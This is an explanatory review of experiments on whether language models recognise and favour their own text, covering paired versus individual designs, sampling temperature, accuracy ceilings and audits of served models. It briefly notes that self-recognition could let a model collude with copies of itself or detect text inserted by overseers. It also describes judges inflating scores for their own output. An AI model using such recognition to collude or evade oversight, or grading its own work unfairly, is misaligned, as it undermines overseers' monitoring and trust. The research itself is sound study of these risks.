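# What counts as a language model's "own" text in self-preference experiments

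## How self-recognition and self-preference experiments work

Developers and researchers use large language models, which are programs that write by predicting how a text continues, to grade writing as well as produce it. A model may score other models' answers on a benchmark, supply the ratings used to train a new model, or check the output of a system that its operators do not trust. The grader and the writer are often the same model, which raises the worry that it will score its own work too highly. Self-preference is an evaluator's tendency to favour its own text, in choices or scores, more than the text's quality warrants. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and researchers study the two together because this ability might cause the bias. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to study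 self-recognition, which is that a model with this ability could collude with copies of itself or detect that its overseers have put another model's words into its context.

### From weights to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the text is complete. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The text starts with a prompt, which usually consists of a system prompt, where a developer sets the model's role or manner, and the user's request.

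Before each draw, the software can reshape the probabilities with a number called the temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 and "snow" 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token. The prompt, system prompt, temperature and any other decoding rules make up the sampling setting, which is everything besides the weights that governs the model's output.

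The surprisal of a token measures how poorly it fits a model's predictions. It is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so "snow" in the example has a surprisal of 1.61 (in natural logarithms) and "rain" only 0.22. A text's average surprisal per token is the logarithm of its perplexity. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token under the model's predicted probabilities, here 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or about 0.5. It is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one dominates.

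Generating a text leaves no memory of it in the model's weights. If an experimenter shows the model that text in a later session, the model receives it as ordinary input and can recognize it as its own only from regularities in the text. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive abilities, therefore describes self-recognition as "amnesic authorship attribution".

### Paired and individual presentation

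Every self-recognition or self-preference experiment has a generator and an evaluator. The generator is the model, together with its settings, that wrote a text. The evaluator is the model, together with its settings, that is asked to recognise, compare or score that text. The two can have the same weights but quite different prompts.

In paired presentation the evaluator sees two texts on the same task, labelled 1 and 2. One is its own and the other comes from a person or another model. A recognition question asks which one it wrote, and a preference question asks which one is better. The experimenter usually records the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" as well as the answer itself, since these show how firmly the evaluator leans. Order matters a great deal here. When Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, swapped the two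 texts, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. They therefore asked every question twice and averaged:

score = ½ × [p("1") with the own text first + p("2") with the own text second]

where p is the probability of that answer as a share of the two answers' total. An evaluator that always answers "1" gets exactly 0.5, which is chance.

In individual presentation, the experimenter shows the evaluator one text and asks it either whether it wrote the text or how it rates the text. The recognition question yields a claim rate, P(Me), which is the probability the evaluator gives to answering that it wrote the text. For example, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a mean P(Me) of 0.85 on 20 of its own summaries and 0.16 on 20 written by humans. The comparison with human summaries is needed because an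 evaluator that claims every text also has a high claim rate on its own.

Experiments that show the evaluator one text at a time score its answers in different ways. Panickssery and colleagues divided the evaluator's score for its own text by the sum of its scores for that text and the rival one. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, counted how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the other text. St. Amand and colleagues gave equal weight to accuracy on the model's own text and accuracy on other text, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 0.5. Their measure marks each answer right or wrong, while the other two compare the model's responses to two texts it saw separately. A model with 60% accuracy by Ackerman and Panickssery's count therefore may not have answered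 "yes" or "no" correctly 60% of the time.

Across 13 models, St. Amand and colleagues found that the paired design gave a higher median accuracy and a wider spread. They attribute the higher median to the extra evidence, since the evaluator has twice as much text and can compare the two styles. They attribute the wider spread to a confound: models tend to pick the better-looking text as their own, which raises accuracy when the evaluator is the stronger model and lowers it when the evaluator is the weaker one.

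### The founding study: news summaries

Earlier researchers had noticed that models favour their own output, but Panickssery and colleagues linked the bias to self-recognition, and most later designs are based on theirs. They took 1,000 news articles each from XSUM, where the human-written summaries are one sentence long, and CNN/DailyMail, where they are a few short highlights. Three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, summarised the articles and then judged the summaries.

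The paper describes fairly fully how the "own" text was produced. Each model wrote its summaries at temperature zero, under a system prompt that began "You are a news-article summarizer" and set the length. To make the results match the human summaries, the experimenters standardised capitals and punctuation and removed bullet points and openings such as "Here are some highlights from the article." For the judging, they used a different system prompt, which described a helpful assistant that compares summaries and answers only "1" or "2". In this study, a model's "own" text was therefore one lightly edited summary per article, generated at temperature zero under one system prompt and judged under another.

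Panickssery and colleagues report that, without any extra training, GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate in paired presentation at distinguishing its summaries from those of humans and the other two models. The weaker models did much worse, with average recognition scores of 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail for GPT-3.5, and 0.51 on both for Llama 2. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from human ones, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the GPT models. In individual presentation, only GPT-4 could still recognize its own summaries to any meaningful degree, and it strongly tended not to identify any text as its own, even text it had written.

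GPT-4 also preferred its own summaries, with preference scores of 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail. Some of this preference could reflect better quality, so Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators to compare the models' summaries. The annotators preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's in 57% of comparisons and to Llama 2's in 63%, much smaller margins than in GPT-4's own judgments. However, they did not compare GPT-4's summaries with human-written ones, so there is no baseline for the comparison in which GPT-4's self-preference was greatest.

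The experimenters then tried to show that self-recognition causes self-preference. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained the finished models a little further) on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the correct answer to "which did you write?" GPT-3.5's recognition score on XSUM rose from 0.54 to 0.90, and its preference for its own summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.90. On CNN/DailyMail, recognition rose from 0.48 to 0.96 and preference from 0.43 to 0.97. Training on one collection also improved recognition on the other. Across all the runs, the relationship between recognition and preference was roughly linear.

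Panickssery and colleagues write that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but Llama 2's average scores at that point range from 0.45 to 0.79 in their table, depending on the datasets used for training and testing. These scores average the model's confidence rather than count its correct answers, which may explain part of the difference.

The straight line relating recognition to preference can also be interpreted in more than one way. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained the same models on unrelated choices, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these runs fell on the line too. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning alone did not create the link. Yet GPT-3.5, once trained to pick the longer CNN/DailyMail summary, dropped to 0.17 on recognition and 0.19 on preference. A simpler explanation fits these results just as well. Fine-tuning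 may have taught the evaluator to choose a certain kind of text in response to any question with the answers "1" and "2", so the two scores would move together without recognition causing preference. Panickssery and colleagues claim only initial evidence for the causal hypothesis.

### Whose summaries did the fine-tuned models judge?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a fine-tuned model's "own" text could mean text written by the model before or after fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues do not say outright which they used, but their procedure strongly suggests that the text came from the model before fine-tuning. They set aside 500 articles "and associated summaries" for evaluation, and up to that point they had described only summaries written by the original models. They discuss the fine-tuned models' new summaries separately, when checking whether summary quality had improved;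 on average, evaluators slightly preferred the old ones. In the preprint, they also mention that some fine-tuned models produced summaries made up only of the characters "1" and "2", which could hardly have served as test material.

The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 learned to recognize, and came to prefer, its predecessor's summaries. The correlation between self-recognition and self-preference did not include summaries it wrote after fine-tuning. Strictly speaking, the generator was a relative of the evaluator, meaning a different model that shares its ancestry, training data or developer.

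St. Amand and colleagues ran a similar experiment and specify that they measured how each trained judge ranked the outputs of its base model, meaning the model before recognition training. They also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text as its own. As a judge, it then ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher on average. This supports the link between claiming a text and favouring it, and suggests that a judge favours whatever text it was trained to claim, whoever wrote it.

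### A chat model and its base model

Ackerman and Panickssery asked whether a model that recognizes its own text does so by knowing its own style or by exploiting some cruder difference between the texts. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, a small open model that comes in two versions. The base version has learned only to predict text. The chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, has also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to answer helpfully and gives it its default persona, the Assistant. If recognition depends on familiarity with one's own answers, only the chat model should have it.

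The experimenters used four sources of text. Three involved summarising or extracting information, from CNN/DailyMail, XSUM and DOLLY. In the fourth, SAD, the model continued a human text from its opening. The chat model's news summaries were typically about one and a half times as long as the human ones, and it used length as one cue. After the experimenters trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its own text from human text in pairs, but it lost most of its ability to distinguish its own text from that of other chat models.

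Individual presentation against human text gave these accuracies, where chance is 50%:

| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| DOLLY | 52.3% (not significant) | 49.5% |
| SAD | 65.8% | 48.5% |

Ackerman and Panickssery's interim figures were about 66–73% for paired presentation and 58–83% for individual presentation. The individual results in the final paper are clearly lower and supersede the interim ones.

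A base model is worse at answering questions of any sort, which might explain its failure, but it did respond to the texts. In untrimmed pairs it judged by length and attributed the longer text to the other author, when the longer text was usually its own. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model had learned during post-training what its answers look like. They also tested whether the chat model was choosing the text with the lower perplexity. This strategy would have worked very well on SAD, where the model's own continuation had the lower perplexity in 99% of pairs with human text, but perplexity there had almost no correlation with the model's answers (−0.04).

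The evaluator normally saw the source article and the writing instructions along with the text. Without them, the chat model's accuracy fell to 40.6%, below chance, on the one-sentence XSUM summaries, but stayed at 65.6% on the much longer SAD continuations.

The paper gives much less detail than its predecessor about how the "own" text was sampled. Ackerman and Panickssery kept the prompts as close as possible to the human writers' instructions, and adjusted them on a handful of texts until the output was sensible. They state neither a temperature nor a system prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the chat model was judging its most probable summary or a random draw, and anyone repeating the experiment has to guess both settings.

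Both studies are early and tested models that are now old, and neither gives a good estimate of current models' abilities. Other early results conflicted with theirs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Davidson and colleagues in which models showed no consistent self-recognition and picked whichever answer seemed best. St. Amand and colleagues found that newer models also tended to pick the answer that seemed better, but when both texts appeared in a single user message, 21 of 23 evaluators had an estimated accuracy above chance against a rival of equal strength. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked to name a text's author from ten candidates scored close to chance.

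### Four candidates for a model's own text

"Self" can be defined in at least four ways, and St. Amand and colleagues list its definition among the choices their experiments did not explore. They sampled test texts at temperature 1.0, while Panickssery and colleagues used temperature 0, and both groups called the resulting text the model's own.

The narrowest definition of a model's own text is same-setting text, which is sampled from the evaluator's weights under one stated sampling setting. The untrained models in the news-summary study judged this kind of text. A wider definition, same-weights text, includes anything sampled from the evaluator's weights, at any temperature and under any prompt. Ackerman and Panickssery's paper supports a claim about some same-weights text, but it is hard to say which without knowing the sampling setting.

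One can also count text from related models as a model's own. The fine-tuned evaluators described above depend on this definition, since the summaries they learned to identify as their own were generated before fine-tuning changed their weights.

The last candidate counts any text that is likely under the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to possible texts, even if another author wrote it. G. reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct identified summaries written by its base model as its own about as confidently as it did summaries it had written itself. This is an error if "own" refers to the weights, but it may be correct if "own" refers to what the model would probably have written.

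## Define own text by the distribution it was drawn from

Each of the four definitions admits some texts and rejects others, and probabilities make it possible to say exactly which. Take a model with weights w that reads a context c while the sampler runs at temperature T. It writes the text x = x₁ x₂ … xₙ with probability

p(x | w, c, T) = p(x₁ | w, c, T) × p(x₂ | w, c, x₁, T) × … × p(xₙ | w, c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁, T)

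The context is all the input the model receives before it generates the text, including the system prompt and the request. The final token marks the end of the text, and any other decoding rules should be stated alongside T. If a three-token answer has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. Its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 2.30 nats, or 0.77 nats per token.

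In this notation, same-setting text must share w, T and the system prompt in c, same-weights text must share only w, and a relative's text comes from a different w. The fourth definition counts any x as own text if p(x | w, c, T) is high.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also defines a language model as a distribution over outputs given a prompt and decoding parameters. Its purpose is to help customers check whether a company that sells access to an openly published model is running the model it advertises. Under this definition, two sources are the same only if they have the same output distribution for every prompt. No experiment can try every prompt, so the experimenter has to choose some.

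### The distribution depends on the prompts

People often speak of a model's output distribution as though the weights alone determined it. The weights determine a separate distribution for each context and setting. To combine these into one, the experimenter must also decide how often each context and setting occurs. If π(c, T) is that frequency, then

p(x | w, π) = Σ π(c, T) × p(x | w, c, T)

where the sum runs over all contexts and settings. Suppose a model produces a certain sentence with probability 0.02 when someone asks for a news summary, and practically never when someone asks for computer code. The sentence has a probability of 0.01 if half the requests are for summaries and 0.002 if a tenth are. The weights are the same in both cases, and neither figure is more truly the model's own.

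*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) includes a fixed distribution over prompts in its definition of sameness. Gao and colleagues compared each of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published. The result sometimes depended on the prompts. Fireworks's version of Llama-3.1 8B passed the test when continuing Wikipedia paragraphs, but failed on coding problems and general instructions. Groq's version failed only on coding problems.

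The context can also change without the experimenter noticing. Chat software wraps each request in a template before passing it to the model, and the default template for Llama-3.1 in a widely used software library adds the current date. Gao and colleagues found that the token counts from this template did not match those the services reported, so they used the older Llama-3 template for their reference samples. An experimenter who generates text through a commercial service and evaluates it on a local copy could easily use two different contexts while describing them as the same.

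### Text a model could write, and text it finds likely

Defining own text as anything the model could have written would make almost all writing every model's own. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so at temperature 1, if no rule removes the unlikely tokens, it could produce nearly any text. Even a passage of 100 tokens that each have a one-in-a-million chance has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is still above zero.

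Some decoding rules exclude texts. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The experimenter's choice of k or p therefore affects which texts are possible. At temperature zero, only one text per context should be possible, but in practice small rounding differences can change which token ranks highest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model on the same input at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

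The text to which a model assigns the highest probability can be one it almost never writes, so a stricter definition that counts only high-probability text also fails. Suppose a model writes 100 words, each of them "rain" with probability 0.8 or "snow" with probability 0.2. The most probable text is "rain" repeated 100 times, with an average surprisal of 0.22 nats per word, but the model would write it only about twice in ten billion attempts. The texts it usually writes contain "snow" about 20 times and have an average surprisal of about 0.5 nats per word. An evaluator that always labeled the text with lower average surprisal as its own would choose the all-"rain" text over nearly everything the model had written.

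A model can also assign high likelihood to ordinary text it did not write, such as a famous passage it memorised in training or another author's answer to a question with one obvious answer. Authorship depends on how a text was produced, so if two models both answer "Paris", the word alone is not enough to tell which of them wrote a given copy.

Checking authorship in the narrowest sense is possible, but it requires a record of the sampling. A sampler takes its random choices from a seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of draws. Karvonen and colleagues run the model again with the same prompt, settings and seed and compare the tokens. Over 98% match exactly when the provider has followed the specification. The method also detects text generated with the wrong seed, so it can distinguish a text from a resample, meaning a second, independent sample drawn under the same sampling setting.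 An evaluator in a self-recognition experiment cannot make this check because it has no seed and no record of the run.

Karvonen and colleagues also criticise a weaker check, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity with each text. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model and send the resulting record. The researchers therefore conclude that the record proves "reconstructability" and not "generation authenticity". The same objection applies to treating low surprisal as a sign of authorship, since low surprisal shows only that a text fits the model.

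### Which text tests which claim

"The model recognises itself" and "the model prefers itself" can each mean several things, and the right text depends on the meaning.

| Claim | Text to use as the model's own | Text to compare it with | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows its own style | New samples under one stated sampling setting | Other models' answers to the same prompts, matched for length, format and quality | Recognition above chance |
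| It favours what is familiar | Its own samples, with a range of surprisals | Other authors' text with the same surprisals | Preference rises as surprisal falls, whoever wrote the text |
| It remembers or identifies its authorship | The particular text it wrote | A resample | It picks the text it wrote more often than chance |
| It treats copies as itself | Text from the same weights in another session or setting, or from a relative | Text from unrelated models, similar in style and surprisal | It treats the copy's text like its own, beyond what style and surprisal explain |

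The news-summary experiments can test the claim about style, but a model that prefers its own summaries could equally be preferring familiar text. Testing the claim about authorship requires comparison texts much closer to the model's own, such as resamples. In a new session, the model can judge only by style, which a resample shares, so success would suggest that the experiment leaked the answer. Within one conversation, the model can read its earlier turns, so a correct answer may show only that it has read who said what.

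### A ceiling on recognition

The distributions also limit how well any evaluator can do. Let P be the distribution of the model's own texts and Q the distribution of the comparison texts. The experimenter shows one text at a time, drawn from P or Q with equal probability. Whatever the evaluator's method, it amounts to claiming the texts in some set A and disclaiming the others. (An evaluator that sometimes guesses at random can do no better than the best fixed set.) It is right when an own text falls inside A or another text falls outside it:

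accuracy = ½ P(A) + ½ [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + ½ [P(A) − Q(A)]

The best possible A contains exactly the texts that are more probable under P than under Q. For that set, P(A) − Q(A) equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, written TV. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no text in common. Therefore

accuracy ≤ ½ + TV/2

It is impractical to compute TV directly, because the number of possible texts is astronomical. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is easier to estimate. It is the average of log P(x) − log Q(x) over texts x drawn from P. The logarithm of a text's probability is a sum over its tokens, so KL is also a sum over tokens. If the divergence averages d nats per token, a text of n tokens has KL = n × d. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that TV is at most √(KL/2), and so

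accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ √(n × d / 2)

For 100 tokens at 0.001 nats per token, KL is 0.1, TV is at most 0.22, and accuracy is at most about 61%. At 0.01 nats per token, KL is 1, TV is at most 0.71, and accuracy is at most about 85%. Both per-token divergences reflect small differences between models. If one model gives "rain" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.74, the divergence at that token is about 0.01 nats. If the second model gives it 0.78, the divergence is about 0.001 nats.

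| Divergence per token | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 55% | 61% | 75% |
| 0.01 nats | 66% | 85% | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it does not restrict the evaluator. The true ceiling can be lower than the figures in the table, because Pinsker's inequality is not exact, but it cannot be higher. The ceiling applies equally to a language model, a human reader and a purpose-built classifier, as long as they see only the text.

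When the comparison text is a resample, P and Q are the same distribution, so the total variation distance between them is zero and the ceiling is exactly 50%, regardless of capability.

Applying the same edit to both kinds of text can lower the ceiling but never raise it. For example, trimming every text to the same length removes a difference between P and Q. This fits Ackerman and Panickssery's finding that, after trimming, their model lost most of its ability to distinguish its text from other chat models' text. Hiding the prompt also cannot raise the ceiling, because an evaluator that has the prompt can ignore it.

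Paired presentation raises the maximum accuracy an evaluator can reach. The evaluator has to decide whether its own text comes first or second, and the divergence between these two arrangements is KL(P‖Q) + KL(Q‖P). If the two terms are equal, the divergence is twice that for a single text, and the limit for 100 tokens at 0.001 nats per token rises from 61% to 66%. We should therefore expect any evaluator to show part of the advantage that St. Amand and colleagues found for paired presentation.

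The ceiling on accuracy matters most when an experiment finds little or no self-recognition. An accuracy of 55% on short summaries might mean that the evaluator is poor at recognising its own style, or that the two models write so similarly that 55% is the highest accuracy possible. To find out, the experimenter can sample texts from the generator, compute their log-probabilities under both models in the same context, and average the difference. This requires both models' probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide and which cannot be obtained for human authors.

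### Testing from samples whether two sources match

Gao and colleagues developed a test that needs only text. The experimenter fixes a set of prompts, a maximum length and the decoding settings, then collects several completions per prompt from each source. For every two completions of the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then adds the average similarity within the first source to the average similarity within the second, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sources. The result, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), should be close to zero if the sources are the same.

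To judge how large an MMD could arise by chance, the experimenter draws two sets of completions from the reference source, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this many times (1,000 in the paper's simulations). If the MMD from the real comparison is larger than 95% of these values, the experimenter rejects the hypothesis that the sources match. When additional reference text is hard to obtain, the experimenter can instead shuffle the completions between the two sources.

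In their main simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 Wikipedia prompts in five languages, completions of up to 50 tokens and a temperature of 1. They tried to detect models with quantised weights (stored at lower numerical precision) and models with a hidden statistical watermark in their text. With an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It had much less power to distinguish 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but it easily detected changes in temperature.

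The test compares how often each token appears at each position, so two sources that match on those frequencies will pass even if they combine the tokens differently. A pass is evidence that two sources are similar, but it does not prove they are the same.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and found that its Wikipedia continuations changed as well. The test detected the change more than half the time after only one pass through the training data, or 42 update steps. Training an evaluator to recognize its own text therefore probably also changes how it writes, even on tasks outside that training.

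Eleven of the 31 commercial services failed the audit. Llama-3 8B as served by the company Perplexity was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. So text that an experimenter buys under a model's name may not come from the distribution of the local copy that evaluates it.

Zhu and colleagues offer an alternative that needs only one completion per prompt from the source under test, but requires full access to the reference model. For each prompt, the experimenter draws one completion from the unknown source and many from the reference model (100 in their experiments). The reference model then scores every completion by the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where rank 1 is the token to which it gave the highest probability. If the sources match, the unknown completion is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores, so over many prompts its percentiles should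 be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from this. It rejects text that is too predictable as well as text that is too surprising, so the 100 rains in the earlier example would fail.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of completions that came from a substitute model from none to all and averaged the test's power over these shares, so a score near 1 is close to perfect. Their test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on three models compressed to 4 bits per weight, but only 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 on 8-bit copies of the same models. When they left the weights unchanged and added a hidden system prompt with instructions to ignore the model's safety rules, the test scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

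These prompts were extreme, and the scores measure how easily one test detects a change, which is only a rough guide to how large the change is. Still, they show that sharing weights is not the same as sharing a distribution. An 8-bit copy has different weights but writes almost the same text as the original model, while the original model with a hidden prompt writes text that is easy to distinguish from its usual output. For claims about style, the 8-bit copy's text is the better substitute for the model's own.

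Simple formatting differences can also decide the result of such a test. On Mistral-7B served through Hugging Face, the MMD test had a power of 1.00, which seemed to show a definite mismatch. Zhu and colleagues traced this to a missing space at the start of each completion, and the power fell to 0.21 once they restored the space. A language model asked to recognise its own text could use the same cue.

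Both tests pool many completions, usually 100 or more, while an evaluator judges one or two texts at a time. So a difference that the tests detect reliably may be far too small for the evaluator to notice in a single text.

### Five models reading one another's answers

A model's predictions change when it reads text from its own distribution, even if nobody asks who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) had five chat models answer the same 20 open-ended questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as its own replies in a chat, and the experimenters recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions.

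Each of the five models had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. An experiment with only Llama as the evaluator could not have ruled out that Llama's answers were just easier to predict. If that were the explanation, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The effect depended on size and training. It was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models of about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers. However, the "self" text in that comparison came from the chat version, so the base model was not tested on its own text. G. and Lindsey avoided this problem in a second experiment by testing OLMo-3 32B at four stages of training, each time on text from that same stage. The base model again showed no gap. The gap appeared after the first stage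 of post-training, at first only when the text was in the assistant's turn.

These gaps cannot go into the formula for the ceiling because they are differences in how uncertain a model is while reading, whereas KL measures how differently two models predict the same text. The matrix also does not show that a model can say which answers it wrote. G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but part of it may come from a simpler process. They found that a model, including the base model, becomes more certain after it reads tokens that surprise it less than expected.

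### Preferring familiar text

If a model finds its own text predictable, its self-preference could be a preference for predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared two models' answers to the same request. Eight of the models that wrote answers also served as judges.

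They first measured each judge's bias against the human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference, 0.52, was the largest among the eight models, three of which had negative scores. Human error may account for some of GPT-4's score. People preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs counted here, so even a small rate of careless votes would make up a noticeable share of the 278 pairs in which they preferred the other model's answer.

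Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by how much the judge's perplexity differed between the two answers. Of the six judges whose perplexities they could obtain, four (Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was similar, these four favoured their own answers about as often as other models' answers. Judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also favoured low perplexity more than people did, although none of the answers they compared was their own.

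The researchers conclude that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text. The evidence for the four judges is good, since the human votes partly control for the possibility that predictable answers are better. But the analysis leaves out GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias, because its perplexities were not available. The explanation also fits oasst-pythia-12b poorly, because its own answers were more predictable to it on average and it favoured predictable answers, yet its self-preference score was negative.

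### Memorised text

Familiarity is a much weaker explanation of which texts a model claims to have written. G. gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct well-known passages, including Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence, and asked whether it was the author. The model's entropy on these passages was very low, as expected for memorised text, but it almost never claimed to have written them. A model that claimed whatever text it found predictable would have claimed these passages. There were only about 30 texts per condition, but the result was far from borderline.

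But famous passages are a special case because the model has learned who wrote them. This gives it direct evidence against its own authorship, and it could still rely on predictability when it has no such evidence. G. also found signs that entropy plays some part. Adding a vector associated with low entropy to the model's internal activity raised its claim rate to about 0.99, and the opposite change lowered it to about 0.05. Both changes affected the model's own summaries and human ones alike, so they altered how readily it claimed any text, not its ability to tell the two apart. The effect came mostly from changing the activity at tokens before the summary. When G. changed it only at the summary's own tokens, the model never started claiming human text.

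The two results do not conflict, because Wataoka and colleagues asked their judges which answer was better, while G. asked the model whether it was the author. A model may well prefer a familiar text and still correctly deny writing it. To test whether recognition depends on familiarity, an experimenter can include predictable text by obscure authors, which the model has no other reason to deny writing.

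## Choose the sampling temperature

Once an experimenter has chosen a model and its prompts, the temperature decides which of the model's many possible texts will represent its own writing. When a language model predicts the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The sampler turns the logits u₁, u₂, … into probabilities with the tempered softmax:

p(i | T) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

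It gives the same result as the 1/T power rule. Researchers call sampling at temperature zero greedy decoding.

### One distribution at four temperatures

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. Their surprisals are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30 nats. The table shows the probabilities at four temperatures and the average surprisal of the resulting text.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Average surprisal (nats per token) | Distance from the temperature-1 average over 100 tokens |
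|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.36 | 6.3 standard deviations below |
| 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | 4.5 below |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 1.09 | 4.1 above |

The surprisals in every row use temperature-1 probabilities, because the generator's temperature affects only how the sampler draws tokens. An evaluator reading the text predicts it with its temperature-1 probabilities.

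The last column assumes 100 independent tokens. At temperature 1, the surprisal of one token has a standard deviation of 0.70 nats, so the average over 100 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.07 nats. The average surprisal of greedy text is more than six of these smaller standard deviations below the temperature-1 average, so sampling at temperature 1 would practically never produce text this predictable.

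### The typical set

The greedy text, which repeats "rains" 100 times, is the most probable single text. It is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times as probable as any one text that contains the three tokens in the proportions 70, 20 and 10. But about 9 × 10³² texts have exactly those proportions, and their combined probability is 1.3%, compared with 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the greedy text.

A sampler's typical set is the set of texts it can be expected to produce. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) defines it formally. For independent draws with entropy H, a sequence of N draws belongs to the typical set if its average surprisal is within a chosen margin ε of H. Once N is large enough, the set contains at least 1 − ε of the total probability. In the three-token example, about 95% of 100-token texts have an average surprisal between 0.66 and 0.94 nats. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*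 (2024) calls text with abnormally low perplexity "over-typical", and greedy text is the extreme case.

Real tokens depend on one another, so these figures are only a guide. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that language models do not meet one of the theorem's conditions, because a text ends once the model produces an end marker. Still, each temperature has its own typical set, and an experimenter who uses only greedy text tests the evaluator on text that the same model would almost never write at temperature 1.

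### Claim rates at different temperatures

G. varied the temperature at which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence news summaries, with about 30 summaries per condition. The model's average P(Me) on its own summaries was between 0.85 and 0.88 at temperatures up to 1, but fell sharply at 2.5 and above.

The flat part of this result may mean only that the summaries barely changed. G. and Lindsey found that this model's median entropy on its own chat answers was only 0.02 nats per token. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9986 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.0014 equally, which gives that entropy. At temperature 1, the sampler picks a token other than the top one about once in 700 draws, so its output is nearly the same as greedy text. At temperature 2.5, it does so in 82% of draws, and the text becomes incoherent.

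*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) also supports the explanation, but only indirectly, because its experiments measured the correctness of answers, not their style. Post-trained models' scores on science and mathematics questions typically varied by less than 10% between near-greedy and high-temperature sampling, while base models' scores varied by up to 31%.

G.'s result suggests that experimenters can sample short summaries from this model at any temperature up to 1 without changing the claim rate much. This may not hold for longer texts, where small differences between temperatures add up, or for models with flatter distributions, which change more with temperature. With 30 summaries per condition, a difference of 0.03 in P(Me) could easily be due to chance. The reported figures also do not show where between 1 and 2.5 the claim rate starts to fall.

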